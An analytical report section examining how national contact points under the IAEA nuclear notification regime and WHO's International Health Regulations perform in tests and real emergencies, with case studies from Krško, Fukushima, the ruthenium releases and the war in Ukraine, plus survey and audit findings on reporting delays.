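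The harm from a missed message depends on where the country is. If a distant country's contact points miss the first message, its officials may learn of the accident from the news a few hours later and lose little except time to advise their citizens near the plant. For a country 60 km downwind, those hours determine whether people are indoors when the cloud arrives.

### Why contact points fail to confirm

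The IAEA did not explain the fall in 2024, but said it was continuing to engage with contact points to keep the channels effective. The most likely explanations are outdated contact details, short staffing and users who have not registered for USIE, and each would need a different fix.

Contact details go out of date unless someone updates them, and a ministry that is reorganising may overlook them. If staff at nuclear contact points turned over by 20% a year, as WHO estimates for the health network, about half the names on a list left unchanged for three years would still be correct (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Office phone numbers stay correct for longer than names, but they stop working when a ministry moves.

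There is some evidence that staffing is a weak point. States can assess their own emergency arrangements against the IAEA's safety standards in an online system called EPRIMS, for which 130 member states had appointed coordinators by 2024. In that year's assessments, according to the IAEA, the two areas with the lowest level of implementation were staffing for response organisations and the management of radioactive waste in an emergency. Infrastructure was rated highest. This pattern would fit a network in which contact points have working equipment but too few people to answer messages. However, the assessments are self-reported and cover whole response organisations, including those that would treat the injured and measure radiation, so a state could be short of monitoring teams and still have a well-staffed contact point.

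Moving the network from fax to a secure website, USIE, made messages faster to send and harder to forge, but it also meant that staff had to be registered. Anyone in the room can use a telephone or fax machine, while USIE requires an account that the person on duty can use. When an experienced officer retires, the replacement can answer the phone on the first day but may be unable to confirm a message on the site until somebody remembers to register them.

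The IAEA tries to close these gaps mostly through training. It teaches the use of USIE in its workshops on notification, reporting and assistance, held in October 2024 and in January, February and May 2025. The January workshop was for permanent missions, which are states' diplomatic offices in Vienna. This seems a sensible audience, because diplomats can press their ministries at home about a dead phone number when the IAEA's messages go unanswered. The May workshop was online, for countries that had registered for the exercise in Romania and so had already shown an interest. Workshops in general probably attract the states that need them least.

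The IAEA has also worked on the website itself. In July 2025 it reported that it had built new core features, including a design for mobile devices, and that the new version would launch in 2026. The upgrades came in June 2026. They should help most with ConvEx-1b, which gives a CA(A) officer two hours to respond. An officer who is at dinner when the message arrives should be able to confirm on the website from a phone, without driving to the office or finding a laptop. The officer still needs an account, and the warning point still needs the officer's current number.

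## 2008 to 2026: Nuclear contact points in real emergencies

Unlike a reply to a test message, a real report can cost a government tourists, food exports or a quarrel with its neighbours.

In 2024 the IAEA learned of 178 events that involved, or were suspected to involve, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities, about one every two days. Competent Authorities reported some of them, and the IAEA found out about others from earthquake alerts or the media. It did not publish how many it learned of from each source.

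Contact points were probably the first to report only a minority of the 178 events in 2024. States shared information on 52 events through USIE in the two years to June 2025, which include all of 2024. Even if all 52 had happened in 2024, they would make up only 29% of that year's total. This bound is rough. The share could be higher because an authority can phone or email the centre without posting on USIE, or lower because a state may post only after the IAEA has asked about an earthquake.

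Few of these events have a public timeline. Those that do tend to be ones that went badly or became famous, along with a few that the IAEA often cites.

### Krško, 2008

At 15.07 on 4 June 2008, operators at Krško, Slovenia's nuclear power plant, found cooling water leaking from the reactor's primary circuit into the sealed containment structure. The leak was larger than the rules allowed, so they began to shut the reactor down. The *Annual Report 2008 on the Radiation and Nuclear Safety* (2009), from the Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration, the national regulator, gives the times of the alerts that followed. The plant declared an "unusual event" at 15.56 and told the national warning point and the regulator, whose director heard at 16.09. At 17.38 the regulator sent a message to the European Commission through ECURIE, the European Union's system for radiological alerts, and at 18.00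 the Commission forwarded it to every national centre. Between 18.35 and 19.00 the regulator reported to the IAEA and to Austria, Hungary, Croatia and Italy.

The IAEA therefore heard between two and a half and just over three hours after the regulator did. That is slower than the two hours the IAEA's manual now suggests for a general emergency, but nobody at Krško had declared one. The water stayed inside the containment and the plant posed no threat to its surroundings, so the Early Notification Convention did not oblige Slovenia to report.

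Slovenia's environment minister told reporters that the nuclear safety agency had mistakenly used a form marked "exercise", DW reported. According to the environmental organisation Bellona (2008), the mistake left Austria, Croatia and Hungary uninformed for some hours. The minister said that staff had spotted the error within a few minutes and corrected it, according to the news blog AtomWatch (2008). The regulator's annual report does not mention the form.

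The accounts also differ on the order of events. Bellona says the neighbours received the faulty warning before the Commission received the correct one, but the regulator's times put the Commission first by about an hour. If the regulator is right, an Austrian duty officer would have had a real European alert from 18.00 and then a message from Slovenia marked as a drill. In either order, the officer had conflicting messages about whether the leak was real.

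At about 19.30 the Commission issued a press release, and journalists across Europe began calling the authorities. World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* reported that Slovenia's message was the first to trigger the EU-wide alert since the system was created. Germany's environment minister preferred an unnecessary alert to too few alerts, while his Austrian counterpart questioned whether Austria could still trust the arrangements. When member states reviewed the case that November, they agreed that Slovenia had not needed to send an alert and that the Commission's press release had been too alarming. They added a milder keyword, "incident", for similar cases.

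Slovenia's contact point was reachable, had the authority to report and was more willing to do so than the rules required, but its message was ambiguous. The standard form was meant to prevent ambiguity and instead created it, probably because staff who had practised with the exercise form still had it to hand. The separate exercise version of USIE should make this mistake rarer, although a tired officer can still log in to the wrong site.

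### Japan in 2011 and 2024

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The table takes the plant's reports to the Japanese government from the IAEA's later study of the accident, and the other entries from the log in IAEA (2011), a report to the agency's governing board. All times are in Japan Standard Time.

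| Time | In Japan | At the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 14.46 | Earthquake | |
| 15.36 | Tsunami floods the plant | |
| 15.42 | Plant tells the government it has lost its main power supply | On-call specialist tells the emergency manager about the earthquake |
| 16.21 | | Manager makes first contact with Japan's contact point |
| 16.45 | Plant reports a nuclear emergency at two reactors | |
| 17.45 | | Receives a message that mentions only another plant, Onagawa |
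| 18.39 | | Asks weather centres to model a release from Fukushima Daiichi |
| 18.45 | | Receives the first message that mentions Fukushima Daiichi |
| 19.03 | Prime Minister declares a nuclear emergency | |

Japan's contact point was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the country's nuclear regulator. It was reachable, and the IAEA got through 95 minutes after the earthquake. But the IAEA made the first contact, on the strength of an alert from its own earthquake specialists. By then the plant's notice of the power loss had been with the government for 39 minutes. Another two hours and 24 minutes passed before the IAEA received a message that mentioned the plant. (The log is not quite consistent, since it also has a first Japanese message appearing on the IAEA's website at 17.06.)

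Six minutes before that message arrived, the IAEA's centre asked meteorologists where a release from Fukushima Daiichi would travel. Its earthquake specialists had named the plant as one of four at risk, so the centre could act on a suspicion before any official message confirmed it.

How quickly Japan notified Vienna depends on which event the time is measured from. The plant reported an emergency at 16.45, and the message that mentioned it reached Vienna exactly two hours later, just inside the limit the manual now suggests. Measured from the plant's first notice, Japan took three hours and three minutes. The message arrived 18 minutes before the Prime Minister's declaration, which followed lengthy discussions among officials. At 20.45 the IAEA (2011) told the public of a heightened state of alert at the plant.

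According to the IAEA's later study, early communication with the contact point was difficult but improved after the Director General visited Japan from 17 to 19 March and the agency posted liaison officers to Tokyo. Information on radiation on and around the site first appeared in the IAEA's regular status reports on 16 March, five days into the accident. Overload seems the most likely cause, as NISA was dealing with a disaster at home while the IAEA, and through it much of the world, was asking for details. Other ministries, including those for science, transport and foreign affairs, also held some of the information, so a single contact point could not answer every question from its own files.

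The IAEA's centre was also stretched. It ran round-the-clock shifts of up to 20 people and drew on more than 200 volunteers from across the agency, including Japanese staff who translated messages. A foreign government first asked about the state of Japan's reactors just over three hours after the earthquake, and the centre sent its first answers to such requests six hours later. On 13 March it had to remind all contact points that the website had information for them.

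Foreign governments gave their citizens in Japan differing advice on how to protect themselves, partly because the delays left them without information on how the accident was developing. The shortage of messages was limited to the first days, however. By early June, Japan had sent more than 950 of the roughly 1,100 documents on the IAEA's restricted website, all under the Convention's voluntary clause.

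Japan's next large test came on New Year's Day 2024, when a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa Prefecture at 16.10. Just over an hour later, the IAEA's emergency manager received a message through USIE that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear plants, according to *From Preparedness to Resilience*, an IAEA article reposted by Energy Jobline. At about midday European time, Japan reported that all its plants were operating normally, and the IAEA passed this on through USIE within seconds. An understaffed office would be most likely to miss a call on a public holiday like this one.

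Measured from the start of each event, the IAEA waited nearly five and a half hours for news of the Tokaimura accident in 1999, four hours for a message that mentioned Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, and just over one hour in 2024. Some of this reduction probably reflects learning, as Japan had every reason to rebuild its arrangements after 2011. But the cases also differ in other ways. In 2024 no plant reported damage to its functions, nobody had to decide whether to declare an emergency, and the news was reassuring. The IAEA also picked the 2024 case as an example of good practice.

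### Two clouds with no declared source

In late September 2017, filters at monitoring stations in Europe began to catch ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fuel that is normally absent from the air. IRSN (2018), the French institute for radiation protection, counted detections in 31 countries. By IRSN's figures, someone breathing the highest level in its data for two days would have received about 0.0004 millisieverts, less than a two-thousandth of the recommended yearly limit for the public.

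In early October, several states told the IAEA about their readings. Its centre then formally asked for measurements, and 36 countries sent them, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The IAEA shared the results with contact points through USIE on 13 October, 20 days after collection began for the earliest sample that contained the substance. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, no institute or nuclear operator had told the IAEA of an accident.

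Scientists could still use the measurements to narrow down the source. IRSN used 368 readings from 161 stations to test a grid of 720 possible release points. For each point, it worked out the release that would best explain the readings, simulated how the wind would have spread it, and compared the simulated values with the readings. For points between the Volga and the Urals, more than 40% of the simulated values fell within a factor of two of the measured ones, compared with less than 20% for points towards western Europe.

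Data from the Russian weather service also pointed to the southern Urals. Its bulletins showed ruthenium at Kyshtym, a town in the region, in a sample begun on 23 September, before any other country had detected it in the air. Deposits on the ground reached 343 becquerels per square metre at nearby Metlino, compared with 78 in Kraków and 20 in Stockholm. Yet in November the state nuclear company Rosatom said that the ruthenium had not come from any of its facilities and that none of them had had an incident, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

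To support this, the Russian scientist Leonid Bolshov, a member of an international commission on the release, cited soil measurements that had found almost no ruthenium-106 next to Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals. A Russian institute had set up the commission, which met in January and April 2018 and reached no joint conclusion. ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by European nuclear regulators, reports that they asked Russia's regulator about taking measurements on site and received no positive answer. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, compared air filters from before, during and after the release. They found a mix of stable isotopes consistent with civilian nuclear activity, which makes secrecy about weapons work a less likely explanation for the silence.

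The network gathered data well but had no way to get anyone to admit to the release. If the release did come from Russia, the public evidence does not show whether the operator hid it from the government or the government hid it from everyone else. It is also unclear whether anyone broke the Convention, since a government could argue that the levels measured in other countries were too low to matter for radiation safety there.

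A similar puzzle arose in June 2020, and this time the IAEA asked directly about the source. On 26 June a media query alerted the agency to a tweet about radioactive caesium and ruthenium at a Swedish monitoring station, posted by the organisation that runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests. The next day, a Saturday, the centre sent three questions to the contact points of 44 states in and around Europe, according to the IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in air in Europe* (2020). It asked whether they had measured these substances, whether any recent event in their country could have released them, and whether it could quote their answers in public. It asked the last question because in 2017 the IAEA had kept the measurements confidential and somebody had leaked them.

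Within five days, 37 of the 44 states had replied, including Russia, and ten states that had not been asked also sent reports. That 84% response rate is twice the share of contact points that confirmed a test message in 2024 (42%). The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers European states over five days and the second covers offices worldwide, usually with much shorter deadlines. But the gap supports the idea that some offices that ignore tests will answer in a real event.

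All the states that replied said they had identified no event that could explain the readings. The IAEA judged from the mix of substances that the source was probably a nuclear reactor, either running or under maintenance. It also judged that the levels were harmless. It said it could not locate the release unless the state of origin reported it. The 84% reply rate did not help, because that state had either not replied, not known about the release or not told the truth.

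### Contact during a war

A nuclear contact point depends on its government having control of the plant. Russian forces seized Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine's largest nuclear plant, in March 2022. Ukraine's regulator still deals with the IAEA, but it no longer controls the site it would have to report on.

The IAEA responded by stationing its own staff at Zaporizhzhia, where it has kept a team since 2022, and at Ukraine's other nuclear power plants and Chernobyl. In 2024 it carried out 86 staff rotations across these five sites, 13 of them at Zaporizhzhia, and published 63 updates on the situation. On 16 September 2025 the Zaporizhzhia team heard shelling and saw smoke rising from three places nearby, and the agency told the public the same day, according to IAEA statements collected in Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*.

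The staff see and hear much for themselves but rely on the plant for the rest. In late January 2026, for example, the team at Chernobyl learned from others that emergency diesel generators had started unexpectedly because of problems on the power grid, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The IAEA was by then also inspecting ten electrical substations that the plants depend on, and its Director General said that technical measures had limits and that the best protection was an end to the war, according to UN News' *UN watchdog warns Ukraine war remains world’s biggest threat to nuclear safety* (2026).

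Resident staff are a labour-intensive substitute for a contact point. Five sites needed about 17 rotations each in a year, so the IAEA could hardly do the same at every nuclear plant. The IAEA also needs the consent of whoever controls the site, and a government determined to hide an accident would be unlikely to invite observers in advance.

Iran's nuclear regulator stayed in touch with the IAEA through the ordinary channel while the country was under attack. On 13 June 2025, when Israel began striking Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA said it was in permanent contact with the regulator. On 1 April 2026 the regulator learned of air and missile strikes on a steel plant that used sealed radioactive sources in its gauges. It filed a report the same day on a public website that the IAEA (2026) hosts for such events, and named Israel and the United States as the attackers.

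Iran's same-day report, sent under bombardment, is impressive and suggests that the regulator's staff and communications were still working. But Iran had a strong reason to send it, because it used the report to accuse its enemies of endangering radioactive material, and nothing in it reflected badly on Iran. A leak caused by an Iranian operator's mistake would be a much better test of the regulator's willingness to report.

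### Whether easy cases flatter the network

One reading of these events is that the network works whenever a state wants to report. Slovenia alerted Europe to a leak it had no duty to report. Japan's regulator notified the IAEA in Vienna on a public holiday, and Iran's filed its report during a war. Even at Fukushima, where the news was terrible for Japan and its regulator, the contact point kept sending messages for months. On this view, the failures come from governments, and better telephones or websites would not prevent them.

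On a more sceptical reading, easy cases dominate the record and make the network look better than it is. As an invented example, suppose that 170 of the 178 events in 2024 were easy to report, such as earthquakes that damaged nothing, and that states promptly reported 95% of them. Suppose the other eight were embarrassing, and states reported only a quarter of those. The overall rate would be about 92%, and it would still be about 91% if states had concealed all eight. A high overall rate would therefore be almost no evidence of how states handle the cases for which governments created the network after Chernobyl. The true rate would also be lower than the calculated one, because events that a state hides successfully never enter the count.

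Both readings can be true, and the cases above fit them both. The cases also suggest a narrower rule: whether a government reports an emergency depends a good deal on whether it could have kept quiet. Japan could not have hidden Fukushima, because the damage was on television around the world. Whoever released the ruthenium was able to stay silent because the cloud was harmless and the evidence pointed to a region instead of a building. No event with a detailed public record clearly shows a government using its contact point to volunteer serious and embarrassing news that it could have kept to itself. The network's proven value is that news that would come out anyway travels faster and more accurately. That is worth a lot to a country downwind, but it is less than the Convention's drafters hoped for.

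Six or seven events are a small sample, and they are the ones that attracted attention. There may be better examples among the hundreds that did not. For instance, Energy Jobline reports that in 2024 a radioactive source was found in a stormwater drain at Liberia's largest hospital, and that the IAEA stepped in before it could cause harm. A hospital or ministry might have preferred to deal with that quietly. If Liberia's own authorities raised the alarm, the case is evidence against the sceptical reading, and dozens of similar cases would be strong evidence against it.

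The IAEA could largely settle the question, without naming the states, by publishing who first told it of each event and how long after the country's own authorities knew. Its centre logged the first day of Fukushima to the minute, so it presumably has at least the times when it was told of the other events.

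## 2003 to 2026: Health focal points, their duties and what audits found

Largely because of SARS, the health regulations give WHO the right to an answer when a government says nothing about a health emergency, a right the Early Notification Convention gives nobody after a nuclear accident.

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new lung infection, broke out in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China gave WHO its first case numbers in February 2003, after WHO had heard rumours and asked. By then about 300 people had fallen ill. The disease eventually spread to more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. Yet China had not broken the health regulations of the time, which dated from 1969 and by then required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not have to report a new disease. WHO also had no formal power to press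 a government on the basis of a newspaper report.

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the present regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007.

### Articles 4, 6 and 10

Article 4 creates the focal point, which writes to WHO. Within the country, it also passes on what WHO tells it and gathers information from the surveillance service, ports, clinics and other ministries. This domestic work is probably harder, because most of those bodies do not answer to the focal point and some may not know it exists.

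Article 6 requires a state to notify WHO, through the focal point, within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations use this term for an extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response. Only WHO's Director-General can declare such an emergency, and most events that states notify are never declared one.

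Article 10 lets WHO send verification requests like the one in the port town, which governments must answer within 24 hours. Under article 6 the 24 hours start when officials finish their assessment, so a government that never finishes never misses the deadline. The nuclear treaty has the same weakness. Under article 10 the 24 hours start with WHO's request, which the government cannot delay. A state that finds evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller, must tell WHO, and that report can prompt a request. The regulations also cover chemical and radiological events. If a cloud as dangerous as Chernobyl's reached Sweden today, Sweden would have to report it, and WHO could ask the country it came from for an answer within a day.

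### What a state has to report

Annex 2 to the regulations is a flow chart for deciding which events to notify. States must always notify cases of smallpox, polio, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), a letter to governments, defines these diseases precisely. For example, a state must report a laboratory-confirmed bird flu virus in a sample from a healthy poultry worker, because the definition does not require illness.

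For other diseases with a record of spreading, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, and for any other event that might matter abroad, officials answer four questions:

- Does the event do serious harm to public health?
- Is it unusual, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is there a real chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Are other governments likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

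If they answer yes to any two, the state must notify WHO. In the invented port town, eleven dock workers had died of an unidentified fever in a week. That is serious and unusual, so the government should have reported it even if no infected person had left the port. The answer to the last question depends on how other governments are likely to react. Fear of a trade ban is therefore a reason to report under Annex 2, but it is also the most obvious motive for keeping quiet.

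Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed focal points in the winter of 2009–10 for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, and 133 of 193 took part. Of those who rated Annex 2, the test for deciding what to notify, 95% called it always or usually useful. They were less well placed to apply it to events other than disease. While 95% could see data on new types of influenza, only 29% could see data on radioactive spills, and 6% received surveillance data from energy agencies. A health focal point would probably hear of a radiation accident late, or from its nuclear counterpart.

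### One country's rules

Britain's protocol for applying these articles, *International Health Regulations 2005*, makes a team in the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) the national focal point. The team acts for all four nations of the United Kingdom, the Overseas Territories and the Crown Dependencies, so a suspected case in Gibraltar or Jersey reaches WHO through the same office as one in London. Anyone with urgent news phones the team and then emails the details.

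When a laboratory confirms one of the four diseases that states must always report, the focal point gets the health ministry's approval and notifies WHO within 24 hours of the confirmation. If doctors strongly suspect such a disease but are still waiting for laboratory results, the focal point may discuss the case with WHO first.

For any other event, the focal point makes an initial judgement with UKHSA's disease experts and, for an event in Scotland, for example, with the Scottish public health authorities. If they decide that the event meets the Annex 2 test, the focal point writes a notification that gives the reasons. It has 24 hours from the assessment to get the ministry's sign-off and send the message. The protocol sets no separate time limit for the ministry, so if sign-off takes 20 hours, the focal point has only four hours left.

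When WHO asks about an event, the focal point sends a first reply and then assesses the event. If the event turns out to be false or falls below the threshold, the focal point tells WHO and informs the ministry, and the protocol mentions no sign-off for this. British officials therefore need permission to volunteer information but apparently not to give a reassuring answer. WHO can prompt a hesitant system to act by asking, but only if it has already heard of a possible event.

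### The 2019 survey

Britain is a well-resourced country with published rules. To cover focal points worldwide, WHO commissioned a study from researchers led from the University of Ottawa. They interviewed officials at 25 focal points and used the interviews to write a questionnaire. In October and November 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared, they sent its 56 questions in six languages to all 196 focal points. Each office chose one person to answer or answered as a group. The researchers received 121 responses, 16 of them incomplete. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

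Of the officials who responded, 93% said they were mostly or entirely familiar with their duties, and 96% said their office had the expertise to discuss an event with WHO. About 17% said their information technology was inadequate for the job. Over 10% had no system to keep the focal point accessible at all times, which is its defining feature, even though the regulations had been in force for twelve years.

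Over 35% of respondents said that officials in other ministries or agencies had to clear a notification before it could go to WHO. Another 15% had never reported an event and did not say whether they needed clearance. If we exclude that 15%, the share needing clearance rises to at least 41%.

Interviews in *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) suggest that during clearance, other ministries may check the accuracy of the documents and other departments may weigh the harm that a notification could do. Many of the officials whose approval the focal point needs do not know the regulations. In the survey, only 55% of respondents thought that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to deal with the focal point. A duty officer with a deadline may therefore have to explain the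 regulations to these officials first.

Respondents also rated how much various factors affected the timely notification of an event:

| Factor | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report an event | 53% |
| Confidentiality of reports to WHO | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's image | 40% |
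| Too little money | 34% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |
| Weak surveillance | 31% |

Concerns about what happens to information after it reaches WHO rank at or near the top of the factors, ahead of money and staff, and workshops and better phones are unlikely to resolve them. Uncertainty over how to report is as common as any other factor, but it is cheap to fix. It is also surprising, since 96% said they could discuss an event with WHO. Perhaps they know whom to call but are unsure which events qualify or which form to use.

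Notifications were slow by the standard of article 6, which requires states to notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an event is notifiable. Of the respondents, 69% said they usually took 24 to 48 hours after that decision, and 28% said they took 48 to 72. Taken literally, these answers mean that at most 3% of focal points usually met the deadline. Many who chose "24 to 48 hours" probably meant "in a day or two" and sometimes met it, but the 28% who reported taking more than two days were clearly late.

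Clearance probably explains a good part of this. In the 2009–10 survey, 89% called the 24-hour limit reasonable, but 40% had to get clearance from two or three people or offices first. Interviewees told Anema and colleagues that this made delays inevitable. The 40% cannot be compared with the later figure of over 35% to tell whether clearance became rarer over the decade, because the two come from different questions. A focal point might need three signatures within its own ministry and none from outside. Even Britain is hard to classify, since its focal point sits in an agency and needs its parent ministry's signature.

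### The 75 states that did not answer

The survey reached the people who would know, but 75 of the 196 focal points did not respond. A focal point that neglects its messages is presumably less likely to answer either a survey or WHO.

The missing responses leave a wide range of possible results. If just over 10% of the 121 respondents lacked round-the-clock access, that is at least 12 states. The share lacking it across the whole network would then be 6% if every state that did not respond had such access, and 44% if none did. The same calculation for clearance by other ministries gives 21% to 60%. The true figures are unlikely to be at either end of these ranges, but the published percentages cover only respondents and probably understate the problems in the network as a whole.

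Respondents' length of service also hints that the sample leans towards stable offices. At WHO's estimate of 20% staff turnover a year, about a third of the responsible officials would have been in place for five years or more (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but 59% of respondents had worked at their focal point for that long. Part of the difference may be because some respondents joined in junior roles and were promoted, or because offices gave the questionnaire to their longest-serving member.

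Respondents may also have given the answers they thought they should. The survey was anonymous, but WHO's regional offices had announced it, and WHO officials had commented on the questions. Only 5% of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. Most of the reasons they gave were innocent, such as a local outbreak with no risk of spread, though one wrote "maybe fear of its impact". Wilson and colleagues found no evidence of intentional non-compliance, but this offers little reassurance because the survey relied on officials to report their own non-compliance. Many would also not know if a minister had decided against notifying WHO before the matter reached them.

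Eight states each returned two completed questionnaires, and the researchers kept the first from each. The duplication is minor, but it conflicts with the purpose of a focal point, which is to give a government a single channel to WHO.

### Ringing them up

A test call avoids most of these problems because the caller can record whether anyone answers. PAHO has tested the focal points of the 35 states in the Americas since 2007, and has done so twice a year since 2012. The table compares some of the results with the number of states that confirmed or updated their contact details that year, as the regulations require.

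| Test | States reached by both phone and email | States that confirmed contact details |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 to 32 | 35 |
| 2021 | 23 | 25 |
| 2023 | 29 | 35 |
| June 2024 | 33 | 35 |
| December 2024 | 32 | 35 |

The first row is inferred from PAHO (2020), which gives 33 states reached by phone and 32 by email. The 2021 figure comes from PAHO (2021) and is generous, since a state counted if the test succeeded at least once that year. The 2023 and June 2024 rows come from PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024).

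The network was at its weakest in 2021, the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Overworked health ministries may have let the paperwork lapse, or moved staff to working from home without redirecting the phones, even though focal points are meant to be reachable in such emergencies. About as many states passed the test that year as had confirmed their contact details, which is consistent with much of the problem being clerical. By 2023 every state had confirmed its details, but six still failed the test.

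PAHO (2025) also published response times for the December 2024 test. Of the 35 states, 24 answered the email within an hour, 32 within 24 hours and 34 within 36. PAHO could reach every state by at least one channel. The duty officer is supposed to answer such an email within two hours, so between three and eleven states missed the target. A day's delay in the first acknowledgement would use all the time that article 10 allows. Even so, the response was much better than that of nuclear contact points, 42% of which confirmed a test message in the same year, though the Americas are only one of WHO's six regions.

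WHO's office for the Western Pacific has run a simulated outbreak nearly every year since 2008. On average it has reached 99% of the participating countries and territories by email but only 64% by telephone, even though callers could try alternative numbers. In 2024 it reached all 35 participants by email and 21 by phone. The phone results are the better test of round-the-clock contact, because an email can wait until someone is at a desk.

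European focal points practise differently. In the region's 2025 exercise, described in WHO's *Joint Assessment and Detection of Events (JADE)*, officials received a series of emails about an invented event and followed their national procedures, with around five hours of active work in a single working day. Unlike a phone call, this tests judgement and paperwork, but it does not test how focal points respond at night. The exercise is still useful. WHO's *Exercise JADE 2018* noted that many focal points in the region rarely had the chance to practise notification because they faced so few real emergencies.

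The best network-wide indicator is whether governments keep their contact details current. WHO had round-the-clock details for 98% of focal points in 2017. *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a set of slides by Dolea, a WHO official, reports that 146 focal points (74%) confirmed or updated theirs in 2022. The other 50 states missed this yearly duty, which takes one email, though many of their numbers presumably still worked.

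In the year to July 2024, PAHO's staff and software screened about 2.27 million articles and picked out 1,999 possible signals. PAHO asked governments to verify 35 of these and obtained verification for 31. That is a good rate, but PAHO did not publish how long the replies took. National authorities were the first source for 133 of the 169 events that PAHO assessed that year, and 104 of those 133 came through focal points.

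### Scores, panels and phone calls

States also assess themselves, reporting each year to the World Health Assembly on 15 capacities, one of which covers the focal point together with wider coordination and advocacy. In 2023 the states of the Americas gave themselves an average of 64% across the 15, down from 67% in 2022. Surveillance scored highest, at 79%, and laws and policies for carrying out the regulations scored lowest, at 50%, down from 55%.

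The region's self-scores fell in 2023, but a year later its focal points were answering more calls than before. These results are compatible because the phone test checks only whether a focal point answers, while the scores cover hospitals, laboratories, chemical safety and much else. The lowest score was for legal groundwork, which is close to what focal points complained about in the survey.

The scores are also biased. A government may score itself too high out of pride, or too low to support a request for funds. An official who has just learned at a workshop what a good system looks like may give a lower score than last year even though nothing has got worse.

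The survey results conflict more clearly with the results of phone calls. Just over a tenth of respondents said they had no system to be accessible at all times, which implies that almost nine in ten did. In the Western Pacific, more than a third of participants could not be reached by phone in an average year. The two groups of countries differ, but much of the gap probably arises because an office with a rota and a mobile number can truthfully report having a system even when the phone's battery is flat.

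Governments can also invite foreign experts to assess them in what WHO calls a joint external evaluation. The visiting team and the host agree on the scores, so the exercise is less independent than an audit, although the host has less room to overrate itself than in a self-assessment. WHO's *IHR Coordination, National IHR Focal Point Functions and Advocacy* sets out five levels of capacity for a focal point. At the lowest, the focal point does not exist or is one person without legal authority or resources. A state working towards the second level makes the office available around the clock and writes and tests its procedures. The third level adds legal authority, the fourth adds exercises and reviews, and the fifth adds lasting funds. No level specifies a share of test calls that the office must have answered, so even a top score does not show whether the office would answer a call.

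WHO's review committees, the expert panels that examine how the regulations work, have repeatedly made similar criticisms of the focal points. In 2011 the first panel saw signs that they were "not yet a timely source of initial, early information". A second, in 2015, called their lack of capacity and authority a key obstacle. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a third recommended staffing them with experienced, senior people who had access to senior officials across government. In 2021 the panel on COVID-19 concluded that their "limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification". The panels probably drew on many of the same officials and on each other's reports, so their findings are not fully independent, but neither the surveys nor the interviews contradict them.

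Dolea adds that responsibility for the problem is hard to assign because, as the 2021 panel found, governments often do not clearly distinguish the focal point, which passes messages, from the authorities that must carry out health measures. When a report is late, WHO can blame the focal point, even though it may have been waiting for a signature.

### The 2024 amendments

The World Health Assembly adopted amendments on 1 June 2024, and they entered into force on 19 September 2025. Some states rejected them, and others have had an extra year, until 19 September 2026, to adjust their laws. Among other things, the amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and set up a committee of states to support implementation. They also require states to report polio caused by vaccine-derived strains as well as by the wild virus.

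The main change for the contact network is the National IHR Authority, the coordinating body that every state bound by the amendments must name. In its November 2025 letter, WHO suggests placing the authority where it has high-level backing and direct access to the top of government, such as the office of the head of state, the health minister's office or the foreign ministry. WHO also expects the authority to bring ministries together and set procedures for dealing with the focal point and decision-makers.

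This could shorten the clearance chain if someone with enough authority used it. A senior official in the prime minister's office, for example, could get five ministries to agree in advance that the focal point may report any event that meets the Annex 2 test, and that they will receive a copy of the report instead of a draft to approve. Wilson and colleagues had recommended something similar, in which WHO would share examples of agreements between ministries and of laws that help focal points do their work.

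The amendments do not require this, however. The focal point is still responsible for urgent messages about events, and the amendments give it no right to send them without permission. The 24 hours still run from the end of the assessment. A government could even slow messages down by adding the new authority to the list of offices that must sign. In the form attached to its letter, WHO asks for mobile numbers that work around the clock for the focal point, but for the authority it asks for ordinary contact details and invites remarks on matters such as working hours. If the authority has to clear messages, one that arrives on a Saturday night may wait until Monday.

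Britain has shown that a state can comply with the amendments without changing much. It accepted them and placed its National IHR Authority inside UKHSA, which also houses its focal point. Under its protocol dated 19 September 2025, the day the amendments took effect, the focal point must still wait for the ministry's sign-off before notifying WHO.

It will take some years to see whether other states do more. WHO kept its old self-scoring form for the 2026 reports and plans a revised one for 2027. Asking states how many hours clearance took for their last notification would reveal more than another percentage for legal capacity. The researchers could also ask the same states their 2019 question about clearance again.

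### The United States outside WHO

The US government rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. In a press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services objected that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. That reading is hard to sustain, because the regulations define WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. The objection had little to do with contact points.

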